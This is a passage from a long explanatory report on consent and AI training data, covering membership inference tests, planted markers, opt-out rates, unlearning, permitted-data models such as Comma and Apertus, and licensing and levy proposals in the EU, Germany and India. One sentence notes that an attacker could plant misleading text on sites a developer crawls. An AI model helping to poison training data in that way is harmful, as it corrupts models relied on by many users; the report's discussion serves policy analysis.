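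xAI also says that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to describe how it builds Grok. In a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, takes California's side. It argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws requiring accurate information about commercial products.

Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits, and the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the EU's summaries may create legal exposure for developers. But rightsholders have to prove that a developer used their work, so a developer can win a case by withholding the evidence. The Commission says the summaries are meant partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

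Developers can also object on security grounds, since an attacker who knew which sites a developer regularly crawls could plant misleading text there before the next visit. That is a good reason not to publish a crawling schedule, but a poor one for refusing to tell the newspaper whether a finished dataset contains its domain. Answering owners one at a time would also protect most of what xAI wants to keep secret.

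### Testing the model itself

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trained on. The newspaper would run the bridge article through the model, note the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and compute the average loss:

```
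loss = −(1/n) × ( log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ )
```

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the loss would be about 0.69, and if it gave every token a probability of one in ten, the loss would be about 2.3. The tester sets a threshold and guesses that any text with a lower loss was in the training data.

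But some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. A routine council notice that wasn't in the training data may have a lower loss than an unusual piece of reporting that was. A method called Zlib corrects for this by comparing the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Another method, which needs much more computation, trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the model being tested resembles.

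Researchers usually report a test's AUC, which is the probability that the test rates a text from the training data as more likely to have been used in training than a text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Early tests reached about 0.8, but many of them used flawed comparisons. WikiMIA, a popular test set, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles from after 2023 as the unseen ones. A program can tell these apart without using the language model, since only the newer articles could mention ChatGPT, for example. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from earlier research that only counted words. It caught 94.7% of the training articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, far better than the best membership test on that set.

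Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data and its order. The team took each model partway through training and compared texts it had already seen with texts it would see later. Because developers shuffle training data, the two groups don't differ systematically. Word-counting classifiers now did no better than chance, and neither did any of six membership tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

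Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing a model with reference models can reveal if a text was in its training data, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for most of their tests. No newspaper could afford to train 128 versions of a frontier model to check whether its articles were used. The method beat chance (an AUC of 0.5), but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. It worked better when a model was trained on the same texts more than once. In one comparison, training a model twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

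*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods that need less computation on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, after matching the seen and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, quality and date. The best methods averaged 0.68, so given one text seen in training and one unseen, they would misidentify which was seen about a third of the time. Larger models were easier to test up to 13 billion parameters, but not beyond that. The highest scores came from curated maths problems. Zlib, one of the best methods overall, scored only 0.59 on data from the first stage of training, which includes ordinary web pages.

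Even 0.59 may be slightly too high. Shi and colleagues dropped unseen texts that shared many phrases with the training data, and Wang's team warns that this kind of filtering can make the seen and unseen texts differ, though a word-counting check showed no difference here. When Shi's team deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. A claimant who chose comparison texts carelessly could therefore get a convincing but false result that a model was trained on the work.

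Testing many works together gives stronger evidence because weak signals add up. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) tests sets of texts and controls the share that it wrongly identifies. The newspaper could test 20 years of articles at once, but it would need similar articles that the model can't have seen for comparison. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the comparison texts, so that authors and columnists with decades of work online can use the method. If the generated texts differ subtly from the real ones, the test has the same problem as WikiMIA. A writer with one short story online has too little material for this kind of test.

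These tests face other difficulties in court. Most need the probability of each token, which chatbots don't normally show. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers developers that paraphrase texts before training, and finds that current tests respond mostly to wording and other surface features. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that showing a work was in a dataset doesn't show that the developer lacked permission. The developer might have had a licence, or taken the bridge article from the aggregator, whose robots.txt file allowed it.

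If a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can search it instead of relying on statistics. Shi and colleagues could search the full training text of the models they tested, and the newspaper could look for the bridge article in the same way.

### Planted markers

Creators can make detection easier by planting a marker before they publish. Suppose the newspaper generates 1,000 odd phrases, picks one at random and hides it in the bridge article. Later it measures how well a model predicts each phrase. Because the newspaper picked the published phrase at random, that phrase has only a one in 1,000 chance of being the best predicted if the model never trained on it.

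*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that readers don't notice, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even when the whole text is paraphrased. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes software that rewrites a collection so that a model trained on it picks up a statistical pattern, which the owner can look for in the model's answers without seeing any probabilities. Marking about half of the training data was enough. But these tests used fine-tuning, where the marked texts can make up much of the data, whereas a newspaper's archive is a tiny part of what a frontier model trains on. Also, few editors would want software to reword their reporting.

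Markers can't help with works already in circulation, and a developer's filters may remove hidden text. The aggregator's copy may also carry the marker, so finding it in a model doesn't show that anyone disobeyed the newspaper's robots.txt file. The newspaper could test for disobedience by putting a marker only on pages the file blocks, though someone might still copy those pages elsewhere.

False accusations are another risk. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* cites a benchmark in which a method that looked reliable for one claimant produced false claims when many owners tested the same model. If 10,000 owners ran a test with a 1% false alarm rate on a model trained on none of their works, about 100 would wrongly conclude that their work had been used.

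### A refusal that comes later

Suppose instead that the newspaper didn't mind AI training in 2023, but changes its mind today and disallows every AI crawler. By now the bridge article may be in several places:

| Where the article is | What the new rule changes |
|---|---|
| The newspaper's server | Obedient crawlers stop fetching it |
| Common Crawl's 2023 archives | Nothing |
| A dataset that a supplier has sold | Nothing, unless the contract requires buyers to delete it |
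| A dataset that a developer is preparing | Nothing, unless the developer checks again |
| A model that has finished training | Nothing |
| A newer model trained on that model's answers | Nothing |

A creator's change of mind could most easily take effect while a developer is preparing a dataset. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* proposes that developers check owners' current preferences just before training, because months or years may have passed since the crawl. It cites in support the 2024 Hamburg ruling, where the court treated building a dataset and training a model as separate steps. Checking again would also help a newspaper that had opted out but later signed a licence and wanted its articles included.

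The check need not take much work. A developer needs only one robots.txt file per host, and fetching those files is a small job compared with crawling the pages.

To check for opt-outs again after collecting the data, a developer would need to have kept each document's original address, and it would check an aggregator's copy against the aggregator's rules. Some domains will have closed or changed hands. A refusal made during a long training run would still not take effect until the next model. The EU template covers what developers did to follow reservations before and during data collection, and doesn't require a later check. AIAL found that developers rarely explain how they keep up with new requests.

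### Removing a work from a trained model

Nobody can find the bridge article in a trained model's parameters and delete it, because each training update depends on the ones before it. To remove the article's influence exactly, the developer would have to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the article, then retrain without it. The developer of a large model is unlikely to do that for one article, and other requests would keep arriving.

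Unlearning methods approximate retraining with less computation. A typical one trains the finished model a little more to make it less likely to produce the article's wording, while also training on other material to preserve its other abilities. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of the standard tests of whether this works. TOFU uses questions about invented authors, and MUSE uses Harry Potter books and news articles to test whether a model can still repeat a text or answer questions about its content. The paper also cites research that recovered deleted information from a model's internal activity.

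Unlearning can reduce word-for-word copying, but passing a test doesn't mean that a work's influence is gone. According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a model can appear to have forgotten a book and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction. It adds that current tests don't cover imitation of style, which worries many illustrators. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing the model alone can't establish that a work has been removed from the wider system. The work may remain in a search index or memory connected to the model, and its influence may return after later training.

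Outsiders would also struggle to check a developer's claim to have removed an article from a model. If a membership test couldn't detect the article in the original model, failing to detect it after unlearning isn't evidence that it was removed.

Unlearning may satisfy a newspaper that only wants a chatbot to stop repeating its articles. But it does little for a newspaper that objects to the training itself, because the developer still has a model built partly from those articles.

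Retraining has a limit too, since it replaces the old model only where the developer controls it. OpenAI runs the models behind ChatGPT on its own servers and can switch one off for everybody. But the developer of an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion, publishes the learned parameters, and anyone can download them, run the model offline, fine-tune it and share the result. If Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion without the lighthouse picture, people who had the old version could keep using it, and the company couldn't trace every copy. A developer that plans to release an open-weight model therefore has the most reason to check for new refusals before training it.

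## Whether frontier models can be trained with permission

When critics ask why developers didn't seek permission, a common reply is that nobody could do so at this scale. The reply concerns frontier training, in which a company trains the largest general-purpose models on trillions of words and other data. Set out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier training needs most of the public web.
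2. Asking everyone who owns part of the web would cost too much.
3. If developers left out everyone who refused, the remaining data would be too poor.
4. A developer that waited for permission would lose to rivals that didn't wait.
5. So nobody can train a frontier model with permission.

The answer depends largely on what counts as permission. A developer can exclude the work of everyone who has refused, which still treats silence as consent. It can use only works that are in the public domain or openly licensed. Or it can ask each owner. Researchers have built fairly large models in the first two ways, but developers have asked owners individually for only a small part of their data.

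### How much of the web has refused

Developers don't need most of the web to train a frontier model. The Olmo 3 team drew its final mix from about one in eighty of the web documents it started with. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that people have publicly posted about 300 trillion tokens of text, after adjusting for quality and repetition. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses a twentieth of that. Developers still need a great deal of good text on many subjects, so it matters which sites refuse.

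The first large study of these restrictions was *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI datasets. It examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that feed three widely used training datasets. In the year to spring 2024, new robots.txt rules fully restricted about 5% of the tokens in one of these datasets, C4, and over 28% of those from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

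The gap between 5% and 45% exists because there is no settled view of what counts as a refusal. If courts decide that a plain sentence in a site's terms is enough, a developer that honours every refusal could lose nearly half of such a dataset. But many of those sentences ban crawling in general, and the people who wrote them may not have had AI in mind.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that sites that disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025 supplied 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. The share has probably grown since then, because Cloudflare and others have started to refuse AI crawlers on their customers' behalf.

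Reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* compared 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable with 710 that it associates with misinformation. Among those with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one.

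Over half of the reputable sites disallow GPTBot, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites do. Suppose a dataset contains ten reputable articles for every misleading one. If all the sites are the same size and half of the reputable ones opt out, the ratio falls to about five to one. That would be a worse dataset, but the developer could compensate by dropping more of the misinformation. It would be harder to make up for the loss of good reporting that exists nowhere else.

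### What honouring refusals does to a model

To measure the effect of opt-outs, Fan and colleagues trained small models on 100 billion tokens each, with and without the sites that had opted out. They applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to pages that Common Crawl had collected years earlier. They also trained a model without pages from 1,158 news publishers, to simulate the whole news industry opting out. Their tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

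| Training data | Average on ten general tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Without sites that refused | 42.8% | 32.0% |
| Also without the news publishers | 42.6% | 31.8% |

Honouring the refusals therefore made almost no difference to scores on these tests. The slight improvement is probably noise, because it comes entirely from one test, Winogrande. If that test is excluded, the model trained without the refusing sites is 0.3 points behind.

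The result is less reassuring than it looks because these models had only 1.5 billion parameters. Random guessing on MMLU scores about 25%, so a model that scores 32% can answer very few of the questions without guessing, and a gap in its knowledge would hardly affect its score. A larger model learns many more rare facts, some of which may appear only on sites that have opted out.

In the experiments, leaving out refusing sites did make the models worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to mislead them. When the team continued training a compliant model with various kinds of refused material added back, the medical pages made a noticeable difference. A medical publisher that refuses is therefore withholding something useful to developers, which should help it negotiate a price.

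Copies explain part of the result for news. The team found that 0.354% of documents in the full dataset shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. After the team removed every site that had refused, 0.267% still did, and many of these were republished articles. Respecting the newspaper's refusal did the models little harm partly because it removed so little of the newspaper's text. If developers had also found and removed the copies, as the proposed fingerprint registry would allow, the harm might have been greater.

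Fan and colleagues describe the compliant data as "fully open". That is generous, since most of the remaining site operators had merely not objected.

### Apertus and the Common Pile

Two larger projects have trained models under stricter rules than most developers follow. Apertus is a family of open models released in September 2025 by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Several of the researchers who ran the opt-out experiments also worked on it. The team used sites' robots.txt files from January 2025 to identify those that refused AI crawlers, then removed those sites' pages from all its earlier web crawls as well. A newspaper that began refusing AI crawlers in 2024 could thus have its 2013 articles removed from the training data, which commercial developers' opt-outs don't normally allow.

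The Common Pile, released in June 2025 by the nonprofit lab EleutherAI and its partners, is an eight-terabyte collection of text from 30 sources. All of it is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. It includes research papers, computer code, old books, government documents and transcripts. The team trained two models on it, both called Comma.

| Model | What it trained on | Parameters | Training tokens |
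|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | Public-domain and openly licensed text | 7 billion | 1 trillion or 2 trillion |
| Apertus | Public data without sites that had refused by January 2025 | 8 billion or 70 billion | 15 trillion |

The larger Comma run scored about 50% on MMLU, compared with about 46% for Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model of the same size trained on a similar amount of text. Comma also did well on programming. It did worse on everyday common sense, probably because people seldom put an open licence on personal blogs or posts about their hobbies. The large Apertus model averaged 67.5% on six tests of general language understanding, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from July 2024 (67.3%). It was weaker than the best open models of its time in mathematics and coding.

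Neither Comma nor Apertus is close to the frontier. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in March 2023, and the leading models of December 2026 are far better than GPT-4. But only some of the gap comes from the data. Comma and Apertus were trained with much less computing power, and the large companies put enormous effort into later training on reasoning and coding tasks. In a fair comparison, with models of similar size and budget, training only on permitted data seems to reduce performance only modestly.

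But openly licensed text may run out before a frontier developer has enough. The Comma team had to repeat some of its sources many times to reach 2 trillion tokens, and a model learns less from text each time it is repeated. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, on 36 trillion tokens, and it did much better. The projects show that a developer can make a useful model under these rules, but not whether anyone could make a frontier one.

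An open licence is also an imperfect record of consent. The Common Pile includes answers from Stack Exchange, whose users publish under a licence that allows reuse by anyone who gives credit. Some users later tried to delete their answers in protest at the company's deal with OpenAI. They had authorised reuse, which is stronger evidence of consent than not opting out, but most did so before chatbots existed, and a chatbot rarely credits the programmers whose answers it was trained on. Someone can also attach an open licence to a work they don't own. The Common Pile's developers call this licence laundering and avoided sources where they thought it likely.

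### Models trained on other models

Developers can reduce their need for human text by training on synthetic data from an existing model. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate a stronger one's answers. Both methods give creators less control over which models use their work, because a new model can draw indirectly on work used to train the existing one.

Suppose a developer trained a model on the bridge article in 2024, and the newspaper refuses AI training in 2026. The developer then has the old model write a million questions and answers about roads and bridges, and trains a new model on those. The developer has technically complied with the newspaper's robots.txt file, because no page from the newspaper's domain is in the new dataset, but the new model may still have learned what the reporter found out.

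Licences have the same difficulty. If a publisher sells a developer the right to train on a book for three years, the contract needs to specify whether the developer may train a later model on the first model's answers after the licence expires. If the developer also sells those answers to other companies, they get some of the book's value without asking the rights holder for permission.

AI-generated images have already complicated one well-known attempt to train with permission. Adobe promoted its image generator, Firefly, as trained mainly on licensed stock pictures and public-domain works. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some by Midjourney, which artists were suing for training on their work. The people who uploaded those images had agreed to Adobe's terms, but the artists whose work had shaped the images hadn't.

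The Common Pile excludes text generated by models that had trained on unlicensed work. Even FineWeb-Edu depends slightly on such a model. Its makers had Llama 3 rate pages for educational value and used the ratings to train the filter that selected the rest. Llama 3 affected which pages were kept but not their text, and it would be strict to call that a breach of consent. But it shows how hard it is to keep unlicensed work out of every stage of a model's development.

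Synthetic data could help with consent if the model that generates it was itself trained with permission. A developer could train a model on a trillion permitted tokens, then have it rewrite them into exercises, summaries and dialogues. But a weak model limits what other models can learn from its output, and no developer appears to have built a frontier model this way.

### The price of asking

The case that permission costs too much often rests on multiplying a high price by a large number. The Anthropic book settlement paid about $3,000 per book, before authors and publishers divided it. A book of around 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens. If every token in a 15-trillion-token dataset cost as much:

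```
15 trillion ÷ 130,000  ≈ 115 million books' worth of text
115 million × $3,000   ≈ $350 billion
```

At the $5,000 per book that Microsoft reportedly paid HarperCollins for three years, the total would be nearly $580 billion.

The price would probably be much lower, for several reasons. The settlement compensated for piracy, and Anthropic was also paying to avoid a trial in which damages could have been far higher. Most web pages take much less work than a book, which takes months or years to write and is then edited. Part of any training set is in the public domain or openly licensed, and many other owners, such as start-ups with marketing pages, would be happy to be included for free. One licence could also cover several models.

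A developer doesn't need any particular book. It can turn down an expensive one and take another on the same subject, so owners compete with each other. When Fan's team removed over a thousand news publishers from the training data, its models barely changed, which suggests that a developer would pay very little to train on any one publisher's work. A publisher with material that exists nowhere else can charge more.

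A different starting price gives a very different total. Chowdhury's proposal for paid crawling uses an illustrative fee of $0.002 per page. If a page averages 1,000 tokens, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens requires 15 billion pages and costs $30 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so neither is much use as a forecast. The total depends almost entirely on what price the owners of ordinary web pages would accept, and hardly anyone has asked them.

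At the low price, the obstacle is the cost of asking for permission. Administering the Anthropic settlement cost about $38 per work. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covered 40.2 million hosts, and contacting each of them at $38 would cost about $1.5 billion. If the $30 million were split equally among those hosts, each would get about 75 cents, so contacting a host would cost about 50 times what the host would be paid.

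The $1.5 billion figure could be too high or too low. An automated offer in a standard format would cost much less than letters and a claims process. But finding owners could add to the cost, because the site that hosts an image may not own it. One social platform can hold pictures by millions of illustrators, and a wallpaper page may give no clue to who took the photograph.

The Delhi High Court accepted the cost premise without this kind of breakdown when, in July 2026, it refused to temporarily halt OpenAI's alleged use of articles from ANI, an Indian news agency. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports the judge's view that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources. That is plausible if developers had to negotiate a licence with every website, but much less plausible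 for a few dozen licences with large publishers, which OpenAI has already shown it can afford.

### Whether rivals would wait

A developer that spent two years seeking permission while its competitors kept training could lose most of its customers. In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. He argues that strict European rules would drive AI companies to more permissive places, because they can easily move data-intensive work abroad. Biga, an economist at Krakow University of Economics, wrote the paper for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, with funding from Meta.

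A law can remove much of this disadvantage if it applies to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they train their models. The EU's AI Act already does this for opt-outs, but copyright law alone often doesn't. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, has pointed to a Munich case about the music generator Suno, in which the court applied American law to training done in the United States.

Companies can also act together voluntarily, as they did in backing the shared training token. That precedent is limited, because asking for permission would be a much greater burden than the token, which affects them little as long as most sites don't use it.

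A developer could still refuse to sell its best models in the EU, and rules for selling there don't bind a developer with no European customers. Competition therefore gives governments a reason to hesitate over an opt-in rule, but overriding creators' wishes for that reason wouldn't make training any more consensual.

### A right to refuse or a right to be paid

If asking every creator for permission costs more than their works would earn, the law could require payment instead of permission. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described both approaches in their classic 1972 article on the economics of law, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something has to buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it without the owner's agreement if they pay a price that a court or agency sets.

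An opt-in rule protects works with a property rule, meaning that developers need the owner's permission to use them. The EU's opt-out gives the same protection, but only to owners who opt out. A compulsory licence is a liability rule, since developers may use any work for a set fee and the owner can't refuse.

Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the case for liability rules with a town that wants to turn land belonging to 1,000 people into a park. The park may be worth more to the town than the land is to its owners, but each owner can hold out for a larger share of the gain, so the purchase may collapse. A forced sale at a fair price avoids this. Biga similarly argues that if every piece of content used for training needs authorisation, too many people hold a veto and nobody can use the whole, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons.

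Holdouts are a smaller problem for training data than for land. A single house left in the middle of a park spoils it, but a model trained without the lighthouse picture is practically the same model, so an illustrator who holds out can't block the project or extract much money. The high cost of tracing and contacting millions of owners is therefore a better argument for a liability rule than the risk of holdouts.

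The plainest version comes from India, where a government committee recommended a mandatory licence in December 2025. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, in return for royalties set under the law, and rightsholders could not withhold their works. The royalties would be a share of developers' revenue, which avoids the $350 billion problem because a share of revenue cannot exceed what a company earns. The plan also addresses the Delhi judge's worry about multiple licences, since each developer would need only one.

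The proposal has stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that the committee's second working paper was due by February but still did not exist in October. Meanwhile, the Delhi ruling has weakened the case for paying at all, because the judge held provisionally that OpenAI's training falls within an existing exception to Indian copyright, a point the committee had left undecided. According to Thyagarajan, developers could still need a licence in some cases despite the ruling.

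For creators whose main concern is income, a compulsory licence could be better than an opt-out that developers miss or ignore. Creators would be paid even if they had never heard of robots.txt, and a reposted copy would do no harm if the payment reached the right person. But a licence would not help an illustrator who objects to helping a machine imitate their style. Under such a licence, Daniel Kibblesmith, who turned down HarperCollins's $2,500, would have been paid but could not have refused the use.

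A levy is looser still, because it doesn't price individual works. Many European countries add a small charge to devices that people use for private copying, and collecting societies share out the proceeds. The German government suggested something similar for AI in November 2026. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the plan, which would charge providers when their systems generate text, music or video that competes with human work. Providers would pay whether or not the output resembled any particular work, and collecting societies would distribute the money.

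Charging for output has practical advantages. Nobody has to prove that a work was in the training data, which outsiders can rarely do, and EU law applies to content generated in the EU regardless of where the developer trained the model. The societies would take a share for administration, and Cornelißen notes that people within them promoted the idea before the government did. It is also unclear which output competes with human work. An advertising picture probably does, but a list of software tests may not.

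The German plan would let rightsholders choose between the two kinds of protection. Schwarzkopp (2026) explains in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* that only those who make their works available for free training would share in the levy, while those who refuse would negotiate their own licences. The plan would also make refusing easier and let rightsholders check whether developers had respected their refusal.

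That is attractive to an illustrator who doesn't mind training and will never negotiate with Google, but it could be unfair to the photographer. If they refuse and a developer trains on a reposted copy anyway, they may get neither the exclusion they asked for nor the money. It also matters whether owners have to enrol. If those who do nothing count as having made their works available, the levy would pay them without showing that they had consented. The government had not published its statement by 28 November, and press reports don't make clear whether owners must enrol.

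Creative Commons proposed another kind of levy to the European Commission in October 2026. The money would go into a general fund for the open information ecosystem, and no individual creator would have a right to a share. This avoids having to work out how much each document contributed to a model, which is impossible. The levy suits people who publish openly and want open publishing to survive, but does little for a session musician who has lost work. Creative Commons would combine it with a standard opt-out for creators and clearer, wider rights for public-interest research.

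Extended collective licensing falls between these systems and an ordinary licence, because it includes non-members but lets them opt out. It keeps a right of refusal that India's proposal would remove, though creators have to know about that right to use it.

### Proposals for a new EU rule

Creators' organisations generally want both permission and payment. Initiative Urheberrecht, a federation that represents about 140,000 authors and performers, used its 2026 statement to the German parliament, *Leitplanken für generative KI*, to ask for an opt-in rule, payment and effective enforcement.

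On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution sympathetic to much of this. According to the Parliament's summary, it passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, and recommends an additional legal framework for licensing. The resolution itself, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls current opt-outs "often impractical" and says they lack the transparency needed for enforcement. It also warns against treating a new licence as redress for earlier unauthorised use.

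The resolution keeps opt-outs and calls for a limited number of standard, machine-readable formats for them, which the EU Intellectual Property Office might manage. Its proposals on evidence are much more demanding. Developers would have to list every copyrighted item they had used, including items used for grounding. If a developer wasn't fully transparent, a court could presume under certain conditions that it had used a claimant's work, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

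This presumption would help the newspaper a great deal, because it now has to prove what only the developer can see. The requirement for an itemised list is harder to meet as written, because a developer can easily save the web address of every document but usually can't tell which of several billion are under copyright or who owns them. A searchable list of addresses would give owners most of the benefit, although it would show the wallpaper site's address and not the photographer's name.

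Such resolutions aren't binding, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Governments have therefore begun to press the Commission as well. Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported on 17 November that Germany and ten other member states had called for new copyright rules for AI. Three days later, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026) counted fifteen states, including France, Poland and Spain. On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) put the number at thirteen, so the count is uncertain.

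The governments want fair payment for creators and rightsholders, more transparency about training data and better enforcement. As Hesse reports, they also want AI companies to keep lawful access to protected works. They therefore emphasize a right to be paid. Governments could satisfy all these demands without giving the illustrator any new power to refuse.

Biga argues on economic grounds for keeping the opt-out. He estimates that the opt-out would add €942 billion to the EU's GDP by 2035 compared with an opt-in rule, while an exception with no right to refuse would add €1.2 trillion. He treats the €258 billion difference as the price of letting creators reserve their rights. He also argues that developers have already invested based on current law, and that compulsory fees now could stop profitable products from emerging, leaving nothing to share with creators.

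His estimate assumes that an opt-in rule would slow AI development substantially, which is the point in dispute. The experiments with Comma and Apertus suggest that a developer can do without a lot of unlicensed text, but they don't settle the question. The gain to Europe also depends on whether European businesses could still buy models from abroad. GDP measures the whole economy's output, so a large total gain could still leave illustrators with large losses.

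Biga acknowledges that no rule gives both sides everything, and he sees the main question as how much growth to give up for creators' control. He also concedes that an opt-out works only if reservations are standardised, machine-readable and clearly valid or invalid. The EU hasn't yet achieved that. He suggests that copyright can protect creators at the output stage. That protection helps when a chatbot reproduces an article, but not when an image generator imitates an illustrator's style.

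The European Commission has not chosen between these positions. In its reply to Parliament, it promised to examine the text and data mining exceptions in its review of the copyright directive, and to explore measures to make licences easier to conclude and help rightsholders enforce their rights. Cornelißen reports that the Commission's work programme schedules a legislative package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the final law, so developers will probably train several more generations of models under the present opt-out.
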